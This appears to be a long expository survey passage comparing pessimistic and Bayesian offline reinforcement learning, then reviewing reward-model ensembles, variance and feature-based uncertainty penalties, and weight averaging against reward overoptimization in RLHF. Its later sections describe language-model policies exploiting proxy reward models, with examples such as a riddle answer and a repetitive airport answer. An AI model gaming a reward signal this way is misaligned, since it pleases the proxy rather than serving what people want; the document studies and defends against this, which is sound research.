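Small differences between published scores mean little. An and colleagues reran CQL on a HalfCheetah dataset collected with medium and expert policies and got a score of 95.0, while the original paper reports 62.4. On the maze tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues couldn't reproduce CQL's published scores despite extensive tuning.

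Pessimistic methods no longer have a clear lead. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tested a Bayesian method called NEUBAY on 33 datasets from the D4RL and NeoRL benchmarks. NEUBAY matched the leading pessimistic algorithms overall and set new records on seven datasets.

### Do the penalties track real errors?

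A policy can score well even if its penalty was the wrong size. An and colleagues found that random actions received much larger penalties than actions from the dataset throughout training, and that the gap widened with more critics. But they grouped actions by source rather than by how wrong their Q-values were. Random actions are also an easy test, since the failure that led to EDAC involved actions close to the data.

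MSG's settings suggest that an ensemble's spread can understate the real error. On the mazes, MSG subtracted four or eight standard deviations. If the errors were normal and the standard deviations accurate, subtracting eight would cover about 80 trillion options at once with 95% confidence. This is only a hint, because a policy search can range over even more options.

Deng and colleagues also found that an ensemble trained on resampled versions of the data didn't estimate uncertainty well enough by itself. Their algorithm, SCORE, first keeps the policy close to the actions in the data so that the critics have time to learn about those actions, then gradually relaxes the constraint.

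Ni and colleagues report that, in an ensemble of learned environment models, disagreement correlates with prediction error. They use the disagreement to decide when to stop a simulated run, not to calculate a penalty. Stopping at a threshold only requires disagreement to be higher when predictions are less reliable, while a valid lower bound requires a penalty at least as large as the error.

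## What pessimism costs compared with averaging over beliefs

A pessimist picks the policy with the highest value in the worst plausible case, while a Bayesian picks the one with the highest average value, weighting each possible environment by its posterior probability. The Bayesian's policy gives the best average result if the prior is right, whereas the pessimist's comes with a guarantee that holds wherever the bounds hold.

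### Eleven arms, two priors

In the earlier eleven-arm example, one arm is worth 0.5 and has 100 observations, while ten arms are worth 0 and have one observation each. The table compares posterior means, using a prior centered on 0, with the rules already described.

| Rule | Good arm's average score | Highest bad score, on average | Bad arm wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimate | 0.50 | 1.54 | 97% |
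| Posterior mean, prior standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 81% |
| Posterior mean, prior standard deviation 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.1% |
| Estimate minus three standard errors | 0.20 | −1.46 | 0.7% |

The narrower prior does slightly better than the lower bound, and the wider one fails almost as badly as no correction. The eleven true values have a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a prior with a standard deviation of 1 is much too wide. The lower bound works here without a guess about how spread out the true values are.

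Suppose instead that the true values of all eleven arms come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the numbers of observations stay the same. A chooser who uses that prior gets an arm worth about 1.2 on average, while one who subtracts three standard errors from each estimate gets an arm worth about 0.75. The lower-bound rule picks the well-tested arm two-thirds of the time, although that arm is no better on average than the others. The original example makes pessimism look better than it is because the well-tested arm happens to be the good one.

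### Nearly every rule has the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, asked whether statistical theory favors pessimism when the data are fixed. They studied rules that give each arm the score

average observed reward + α/√(number of observations).

A negative α gives a lower bound, zero gives the raw estimate, and a positive α gives an upper bound, which favors the arms with the least data. This optimism is common when a system can learn from its choices, but it seems reckless when it can't.

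They measured each rule by its largest possible expected loss over all sets of true values between 0 and 1, with the number of observations of each arm held fixed. For k arms, every α between −√(2·ln(k/δ)) and √(2·ln(k/δ)) gives a loss of at most

12 · √(ln(k/δ)/n_min),

where n_min is the number of observations of the least-tested arm and δ is a number that depends on k and n_min. No rule can guarantee a loss below a constant divided by √n_min. Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are therefore all optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor.

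This is because the best arm may have the fewest observations, and then no rule can reliably recognize it. The guarantee is also weak. With eleven arms, its bound on the loss stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until every arm has about 450 observations.

The rules perform very differently on particular problems. Choosing the arm with the highest lower bound works well if at least one good arm has plenty of data. For the upper-bound rule to work well, all the arms worse than some good arm need plenty of data, so that it can rule them out. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 arms. Pessimism did better when 30% of the data came from the best arm or the tenth best, and optimism did better when the best arms had hardly any data.

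The condition for pessimism is easier to meet. If a random half of ten arms have unlimited data and the rest have one observation each, the paper's upper bound on the loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With two arms, one of them well tested, this is guaranteed in only half of cases. In simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism beat both other rules rose quickly toward 100% as the number of arms grew.

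### A criterion that favors pessimism

Xiao and colleagues proved that, for a fixed dataset, no rule comes close to the best achievable result on every problem. With two arms, for example, a rule that picks the second unless the first leads by a clear margin does extremely well when the second arm is better, and its worst case is still acceptable. A rule that favors the first arm in the same way does equally well when the first arm is better. No single rule can match both, and the ratio by which it falls short grows without limit as the data increase.

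They therefore proposed dividing the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value, even when the best arm is known. The lower-bound rule's loss stays within a logarithmic factor of this difficulty on every problem, but the ratio for the greedy and optimistic rules can grow without limit.

In the eleven-arm example, the average of the good arm's 100 observations is typically off by 0.08. The greedy rule, which picks the arm with the highest raw estimate, loses about 0.49, or six times as much. With 10,000 observations of the good arm, the typical error falls to 0.008, but the greedy rule still loses 0.49, about 60 times that error, because its loss comes from the ten barely tested arms. The lower-bound rule's loss is close to zero in both cases.

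This criterion allows a large loss when the best option is hard to evaluate, but penalizes one when the data show clearly how good that option is. Someone who expects the data to cover the best option has reason to accept the criterion, but it is a poor guide for someone who suspects that the data leave that option out.

### An arm that nobody has tried

Ni and colleagues studied a dataset with 1,000 pulls of one arm, which pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and no pulls of a second arm. An ensemble of reward models trained on these data makes similar predictions for the first arm but conflicting ones for the second, so the estimated uncertainty is about ten times as large for the second arm. If the developer subtracts a large enough multiple of that uncertainty from each arm's predicted reward, the agent always pulls the first arm, even if the second one pays 99% of the time.

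Their Bayesian agent has no penalty, and it remembers what has happened since the start of the episode. It trains on many versions of the problem, and the second arm is better in some and worse in others. It learns to try the unseen arm for a while and then keep whichever arm seems better. In tests of 100 pulls, it earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the second arm was worse and much more when that arm was better.

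In a simple version, every payout rate for the second arm is equally likely. An agent tries that arm five times and keeps it only if it paid at least three times.

| Second arm's payout rate | Penalized agent, expected total | Agent that tries five times, expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 48 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 |
| Average over all rates | 50 | 60 |

All of this advantage comes from learning after deployment. If the agent had to commit to one arm for all 100 pulls, the second arm's expected payout rate would be 50%, the same as the first arm's. The Bayesian agent would then expect 50 payouts from either arm, no more than the pessimist gets. Averaging over beliefs can still improve a one-off choice, as it did with the eleven random arms, but only if the prior contains useful information about which option is better.

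### Overestimation where simulated runs end

In robot tasks, removing the penalty from a model-based method usually makes value estimates explode, and most researchers had blamed errors in the learned model of the environment. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true environment. With no model error, the penalties for model uncertainty drop to zero. Performance did not improve, as it should have if model error were the whole problem.

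The table gives scores on four D4RL datasets for MOBILE, the penalty method described earlier, and for RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true environment | RAVL, true environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
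| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause is that the simulated runs are short. To keep model errors from building up, developers start each run from a state in the data and often stop it after one to five steps. Some states can be reached only on the last step. Training uses the estimated values of these "edge-of-reach" states as targets for the step before, but never updates them, because no simulated run continues from there. The policy learns to seek out whichever of these states has the most inflated value, and the error spreads backward to other states.

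In a small test task, supplying the correct values for edge-of-reach states restored normal learning, even though these made up only 0.4% of the states in training. The simulated rewards on D4RL are also evidence against model error as the cause of the overestimation. Value estimates rose above 10 billion, which would require rewards of around 100 million per step, but the learned model's rewards averaged less than 5 and were no higher than the true ones.

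RAVL, like EDAC, is pessimistic because it takes the minimum of an ensemble of Q-functions. But its penalty depends on uncertainty about values, which remains high at the edge even when the model is perfect. Older penalties seem to have worked partly by accident. MOPO's penalty correlates with the disagreement among RAVL's Q-functions, at 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, probably because both grow with distance from the data. So a good score doesn't show that a method's penalty corrects the model errors it was meant to correct. Sims and colleagues note that the learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks and that model error may matter more elsewhere.

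### Longer runs instead of a penalty

Ni and colleagues tackled the same problem by making the simulated runs much longer. A run of H steps gives the starting action the target

sum of discounted simulated rewards + γᴴ · (estimated value at the end of the run).

With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 at the end of a rollout adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512 steps. But a longer rollout also makes the target depend more on simulated rewards, and the model's errors accumulate over more steps.

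Their algorithm, NEUBAY, works as follows:

1. Train 128 models of the environment and keep the 100 that predict held-out data best. These stand in for the posterior distribution.
2. Pick one model and a starting point from the data, together with everything that happened before it. Use the same model for the entire run, so that each run takes place in one consistent possible world.
3. End the run if the models disagree more about the next step than they do anywhere in the dataset, or if the task ends.
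4. Train a policy with memory on a mixture of real and simulated experience, with no penalty for uncertainty.

The models also use layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Without it, the predicted states in one test began to diverge after about ten steps.

On most tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of the runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When runs ended as soon as disagreement exceeded its level on 90% of the data, they typically lasted between 1 and 10 steps. This earlier cutoff lowered the average score on D4RL's running tasks from 80.1 to 22.5. Scores fell to near zero on 16 datasets across the benchmarks, and the value estimates were far too high.

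NEUBAY set its records on seven of the 33 datasets by margins of 0.1 to 10.9 points, and three of those gains were statistically significant. Its averages were below those of the best pessimistic method in every group:

| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running tasks | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running tasks | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 35.2 |
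| D4RL mazes | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

The maze comparison covers only model-based methods. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in offline research but impossible for someone who has only a dataset.

### Settings between the worst case and the average

A developer can combine pessimism with averaging. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) draw N models from a larger pool and keep the k that predict the lowest future value for an action. They then average those predictions with weights proportional to exp(−value/λ), so the lowest predictions count most.

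Suppose three models predict values of 10, 6 and 2, and the method keeps all three. The plain average is 6 and the worst case is 2. With λ = 4, the weights are 9%, 24% and 67%, and the result is 3.7. A larger λ moves the result toward the plain average. Keeping only one model gives the worst case. Lin and colleagues prove that the estimate never falls as k increases and, on average, never rises as N increases.

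They describe the weighted distribution as a posterior belief, but a model gets extra weight because it predicts a bad outcome, not because it fits the data better. The developer can tune this pessimism but still has to decide how much the task needs.

### Which data suit which approach

Ni and colleagues sorted their 33 datasets by the quality of the recorded behavior and by how much of the environment it covered. They counted NEUBAY among the best if its score was statistically indistinguishable from the highest.

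| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Pessimism is the better choice when the data come from a competent policy that rarely varied its behavior. Staying close to that policy works well, and the data provide little information for building a posterior about other behavior. On a Hopper dataset of this kind, adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. When the recorded behavior is poor, staying close to it leads to poor results, and heavy penalties made NEUBAY significantly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets. But there are exceptions, such as data from a random Hopper policy, where a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 24.5 to 48.2.

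The benchmarks give mixed evidence on how much adaptation contributed. Without its memory, NEUBAY can't use what it observed earlier in an episode. Removing the memory lowered the average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's running tasks but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL's. On the four mazes where NEUBAY made progress, removing it cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3. Memory may have mattered less on the running tasks because a robot that can already run gains little from experimenting.

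Adapting requires feedback during use, enough time to benefit from it, and early mistakes that do little harm. A warehouse robot that can try a new grip and drop a few boxes may meet all three conditions. A system that sets drug doses may not, because an early mistake could kill a patient. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty in safety-critical settings.

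## Reward-model ensembles and the rules for combining their scores

Training a language model against a reward model resembles offline reinforcement learning, because the reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons and the policy can drift to responses unlike any the raters saw. An ensemble can detect this drift if its members give similar scores to familiar responses and different scores to unfamiliar ones. To test this, researchers need to know the true value of many responses, and human judgments on that scale are too expensive.

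### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human raters by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and treated its scores as the true value. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score is U, and the gold model's score is V.

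As optimization went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

If the original policy's gold score is 0, these curves describe the gold score after optimization:

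- best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is at about n = 1,400, and drawing more responses makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results for n up to 60,000.

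Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

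The fall in the gold score shows that the proxy's errors were not just independent normal noise, which would have let the gold score keep rising. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart for the fall, which uniform shrinkage can't fix. An ensemble might fix it, because its members can disagree more about some responses than about others.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as n grew.

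| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A single prompt doesn't follow the smooth average curve. The gold model also rates "pothole" above "sponge", the riddle's usual answer. The test bed measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this second gap the main limitation of their work.

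Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study the effect of more data. They trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and found the n, up to 8,192, that gave each proxy its highest gold score. With M comparisons, the peak gold score rose linearly with √ln(M), which grows by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. They also proved, for a simplified problem with normally distributed rewards, that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of ln(M) and the KL divergence. A developer with more data can therefore let the policy move only slightly further.

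### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

If more data brings slow progress, a developer can use a larger reward model, but that requires a larger pretrained language model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, point out that an ensemble only requires fine-tuning several copies of a model that already exists. They tested three rules for turning the members' scores into one:

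- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization.
- **Variance penalty:** the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models give response A the scores 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0, and give response B the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The variance is 2.4 for A and 0.16 for B.

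| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.2 | A |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | B |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 | 2.2 − 0.08 = 2.12 | B |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 3.0 − 0.24 = 2.76 | 2.2 − 0.016 = 2.18 | A |

The better choice depends on whether the fifth model's score of 0 reflects a real flaw in A or an error of its own.

Taking the mean of the models' scores works by canceling their errors. If five models have independent errors of equal size, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the error by more than half. Among a thousand equally good responses, the top score then overstates the response's quality by about 1.4 standard deviations of a single model's error, down from 3.2 with one model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls only to about 2.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab,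 2026) gives the formula for the variance of an average used here. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves, under assumptions described as mild, that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the trained policy's true reward and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. This can hold only if the models' errors cancel out in the average.

The mean offers little protection against one badly wrong member. If one of five models overrates a response by 100, the mean rises by 20. The minimum is too high only if every member overrates the response, but one mistaken low score can rule out a good response.

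Taking the minimum score deducts an amount proportional to the standard deviation, as with the minimum of several Q-functions. For five normally distributed scores, the deduction averages 1.16 standard deviations. The variance penalty grows with the square of the standard deviation. With λ = 0.5, the two rules deduct about the same amount when the standard deviation is 2.3, and the variance penalty deducts less than the minimum below that point and more above it. The right λ also depends on the units. If a developer doubles all the scores, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so λ must be halved to keep the same ranking.

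### Five reward models that differ only in their random seed

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, an open framework for simulating human feedback, as their gold model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Human raters often disagree roughly a quarter of the time or more, so the researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped.

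The five proxies started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on identical data. They differed only in the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4. All three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result of using each of the five reward models alone. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

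A percentage gain in a reward score is hard to interpret, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores and leave the zero point arbitrary. Win rates are clearer, so the table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher than a single reward model's, with 25% label noise and λ = 0.5.

| Method and proxy size | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
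| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain in score thus corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. In best-of-n, most of the advantage came from using five models, and penalizing disagreement among them added less than four percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the penalty added seven or eight points, perhaps because the policy can move much further from its starting point.

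Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or subtracting a variance penalty reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it and barely lowered the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score significantly. The ensembles probably did better because both rules, unlike a KL penalty, mainly lower the scores of responses that the members disagree about.

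The disagreement between the reward models during training fits this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores rose about two and a half times when the policy maximized their mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. A policy that maximizes the mean can gain from responses that one or two models overrate, and those responses also increase the variance.

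Developers can't easily avoid the problem by picking the best of the five models, because a model with lower error on held-out comparisons isn't always more robust to overoptimization. In one set of proxies, the model with the highest held-out error showed no overoptimization, while others with lower error did.

Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three. The variance penalty worked for a wide range of λ. The benefits also persisted with 35% label noise and with training extended from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

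When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model wrote a long paragraph that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the ensemble's minimum score and with the variance penalty gave more varied answers, but both got the distance wrong, one putting the airport 43 miles away and the other 70.

The study used one family of small models and did not update the reward models with new feedback. Later in 2023, Eisenstein and co-authors found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the reward models in an ensemble can share a flaw.

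### One formula for the three rules

Coste and colleagues presented the three rules as separate methods. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived them from a single formula. They treat the reward r of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q to make the reward look worse, but pays a charge of β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

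minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)].

To find it, let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and define a new distribution

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C,

which shifts weight from high rewards to low ones. Writing out the definition of KL divergence shows that, for every Q,

average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · ln C.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best with Q = Q*, which leaves

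pessimistic score = −β · ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. For an ensemble of five, p gives each member's score a probability of one-fifth.

The three rules follow from different assumptions about β and p:

- **Mean:** as β grows without limit, any change to p becomes too expensive, and the score approaches the mean.
- **Minimum:** as β approaches zero, changes cost almost nothing. The adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score.
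- **Variance penalty:** if p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), so λ = 1/(2β).

The value of λ comes from a trade-off between how far the adversary lowers the scores and the penalty for doing so. When p is normal, the adversary's best move is to shift the distribution down by x, which incurs a penalty of β·x²/(2σ²). The net reduction, x − β·x²/(2σ²), is largest at x = σ²/β, where the penalty cancels half the shift and leaves σ²/(2β).

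For response A, with scores of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0, the full formula and the variance penalty give these results:

| β | Full formula | Variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.87 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −9.00 |

The two rules agree when β is large. When β is small, the variance penalty gives a score far below 0, the lowest score from any of the five models. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores can justify a score that low.

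This matters because Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the strength of the KL penalty in training, so that developers no longer have to tune λ. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that worked well for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, at least a hundred times the values they tested, 0.1 and 0.5. At that setting, the full formula gives response A a score of 0.02, practically the same as the minimum, which also worked well. The problem therefore comes from combining a small β with the assumption of a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues call the shared β a simplification and allow for two different values, but they ran no experiments to find the right ratio.

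### When uncertainty raises the score

Hahami and colleagues also show that a Bayesian derivation can reward uncertainty instead of penalizing it. Researchers sometimes describe training with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior over responses. The evidence is an imagined event, "this response is optimal", whose probability is exp(r/β) once the rewards have been shifted so that none is above zero. If r is uncertain, the probability of the event is the average of exp(r/β). The resulting policy is the one that ordinary training would produce with the reward

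β · ln E[exp(r/β)].

This is the pessimistic formula with both minus signs removed. The exponential function curves upward, so a reward above the mean raises the average more than an equally likely reward the same distance below the mean lowers it. For a normal distribution, the score is μ + σ²/(2β). With β = 1, response A scores 3.6, up from its mean of 3.0, while response B scores 2.3, up from 2.2. A policy trained on these scores would favor responses that the reward models disagree about, which are the ones an ensemble is supposed to guard against.

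The bonus comes from the imagined event, not from Bayesian reasoning in general. A Bayesian who maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the posterior mean, without adding or subtracting anything for uncertainty.

### Estimating a variance from five scores

For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty over the full formula, which is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. But five scores give only a rough estimate of a variance. If K scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the typical relative error of the estimated variance is

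√(2/(K − 1)),

or 71% for K = 5. In nine cases out of ten, the estimate is between 0.18 and 2.4 times the true variance, so two responses with the same real uncertainty can easily receive very different penalties. Hahami and colleagues divide the sum of squared distances by K − 1, while Coste and colleagues divide by K. For five models, that makes the variance 20% smaller, a minor difference next to the sampling error.

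Even an exact variance may not match the real uncertainty about the reward, though tuning λ by hand may partly compensate. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways to estimate reward uncertainty and found that the reward model's size and initialization had the greatest effect on accuracy and calibration.

A larger ensemble would reduce the sampling error, but slowly. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 200 reward models, each scoring every response. This helps explain the interest in uncertainty estimates that need only one model.

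## Uncertainty penalties that need only one reward model

Training a policy against five reward models requires keeping all five in memory and running each on every response. The same resources could go into one larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate uncertainty from a single model, or to get the benefits of an ensemble from models that share most of their weights.

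### Distance from the training data

A reward model has two parts. A large pretrained network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ. A final layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, penalize uncertainty about those weights:

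penalty = b · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

The matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are only two features and the constant is 1. A hundred training responses have features (1, 0) and four have (0, 1), so Λ has 101 and 5 on its diagonal. A new response with features (1, 0) gets a penalty of b·√(1/101), or 0.10b. One with (0, 1) gets 0.45b, and one with (0, 3) gets 1.34b.

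Jin and colleagues use the same deduction, with a different multiplier, in linear problems. Their theorem assumes fixed features, whereas a reward model's features change during training. Zhang and colleagues get a similar bound by assuming an infinitely wide network. They drop a constant from the bound because it is the same for every response. This doesn't affect the ranking, but the penalized score is no longer a true lower bound.

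*Helping or Herding?* (2023), the ensemble study by Eisenstein and co-authors, points out that such penalties account for the limited number of comparisons but not for uncertainty in the pretrained features. If the network gives a correct proof and a subtly wrong one nearly the same features, they get nearly the same score and penalty. The formula can also overstate how much the data reveal. If both responses in every training pair are equally polite, the comparisons contain no information about the weight on politeness, but Λ still counts each response as evidence.

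The penalty adds very little computation, because a developer can compute Λ⁻¹ once and reuse it. To test it, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The penalty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened during training. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which together are about as large, tracked the gap less well. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the disagreement didn't rise steadily with the gap, and using five such models didn't help.

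Subtracting the penalty from each score assumes the worst about every response separately. Zhang and colleagues' full method, AdvPO, looks for the single set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. This reduces the policy's average score by

b · √(gᵀΛ⁻¹g),

where g is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of some acceptable reference responses. Suppose half of the policy's responses have the features (0, 1), the other half have (0, −1), and the reference responses average (0, 0). Separate penalties would cost 0.45b per response, but AdvPO deducts nothing. If the second weight is too high, the reward model overrates one half by as much as it underrates the other, so the average is still correct.

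Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on real preference data and had GPT-4 and human raters compare the resulting policies. The table shows how often the first policy won and lost. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue, win–lose | Summaries, win–lose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties vs. no penalty | 33.5%–27.0% | 50%–30% |
| Separate penalties vs. three small reward models | 39.5%–31.0% | 64%–26% |
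| AdvPO vs. no penalty | 31.0%–20.0% | 75%–18% |
| AdvPO vs. no penalty, with reference responses | 35.5%–25.0% | 55%–39% |
| AdvPO vs. separate penalties | 36.0%–24.5% | 67%–30% |

Much of AdvPO's lead on summaries comes from the reference responses. When ordinary training used them too, the lead fell from 57 percentage points to 16. The ensemble in the comparison was made of smaller models, so the test shows that AdvPO does better for a given amount of memory, but not that it would beat an ensemble of five full-sized reward models.

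### Ensembles that share a network

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained network and trains a small addition to its weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the addition might be the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, which together contain 0.4% as many numbers as the original. An ensemble can then consist of one large network and several of these additions, called adapters.

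In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that adapters with different random starting weights behaved too similarly to give good uncertainty estimates. They therefore added a training term that pushes the adapters' matrices toward independent directions. As with EDAC's diversity term, the spread of the scores then depends partly on a setting the developer chooses.

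During training, they subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of the adapters' scores from the reward. They argue that a KL penalty alone gives weak protection against bad responses that the policy rarely produces. If training has cut a bad response's probability from 0.001 to 0.0005, the logarithm in the KL penalty is ln(0.5), or −0.69, so the penalty raises that response's score. If the reward model also overrates the response, only the standard deviation penalty could hold it back, and only if the adapters disagree about it.

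Zhai and colleagues report that the uncertainty penalty was pivotal in reducing overoptimization on two datasets. Zhang and colleagues got a much worse result with five adapters. AdvPO beat the adapter ensemble by 65.5% to 19.0% on dialogue and by 84% to 16% on summaries, wider margins than it had over training with no penalty. This suggests that the adapter ensemble did worse than no penalty in their test, although they didn't compare the two directly. Adapters save memory, but they save less time because the developer still has to compute a score with each one.

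Weight averaging also avoids running several reward models. In *WARM*, a Google DeepMind paper, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, using different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints. They then averaged the models' weights to get a single reward model. This works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network have similar enough weights, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would produce a useless model. The averaged model was at least as accurate as the individual models were on average.

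To a first approximation, the merged model gives the same scores as the mean of the ensemble. Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer model to explain how the two differ. If each training run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging the weights gives it p². A quirk that appears in one run out of five keeps 20% of its influence when scores are averaged and 4% when weights are averaged. A feature that every run learns keeps all of its influence under both methods, whether or not it is a good guide to quality. Consistent with this, when they flipped 25% of the training labels, the merged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

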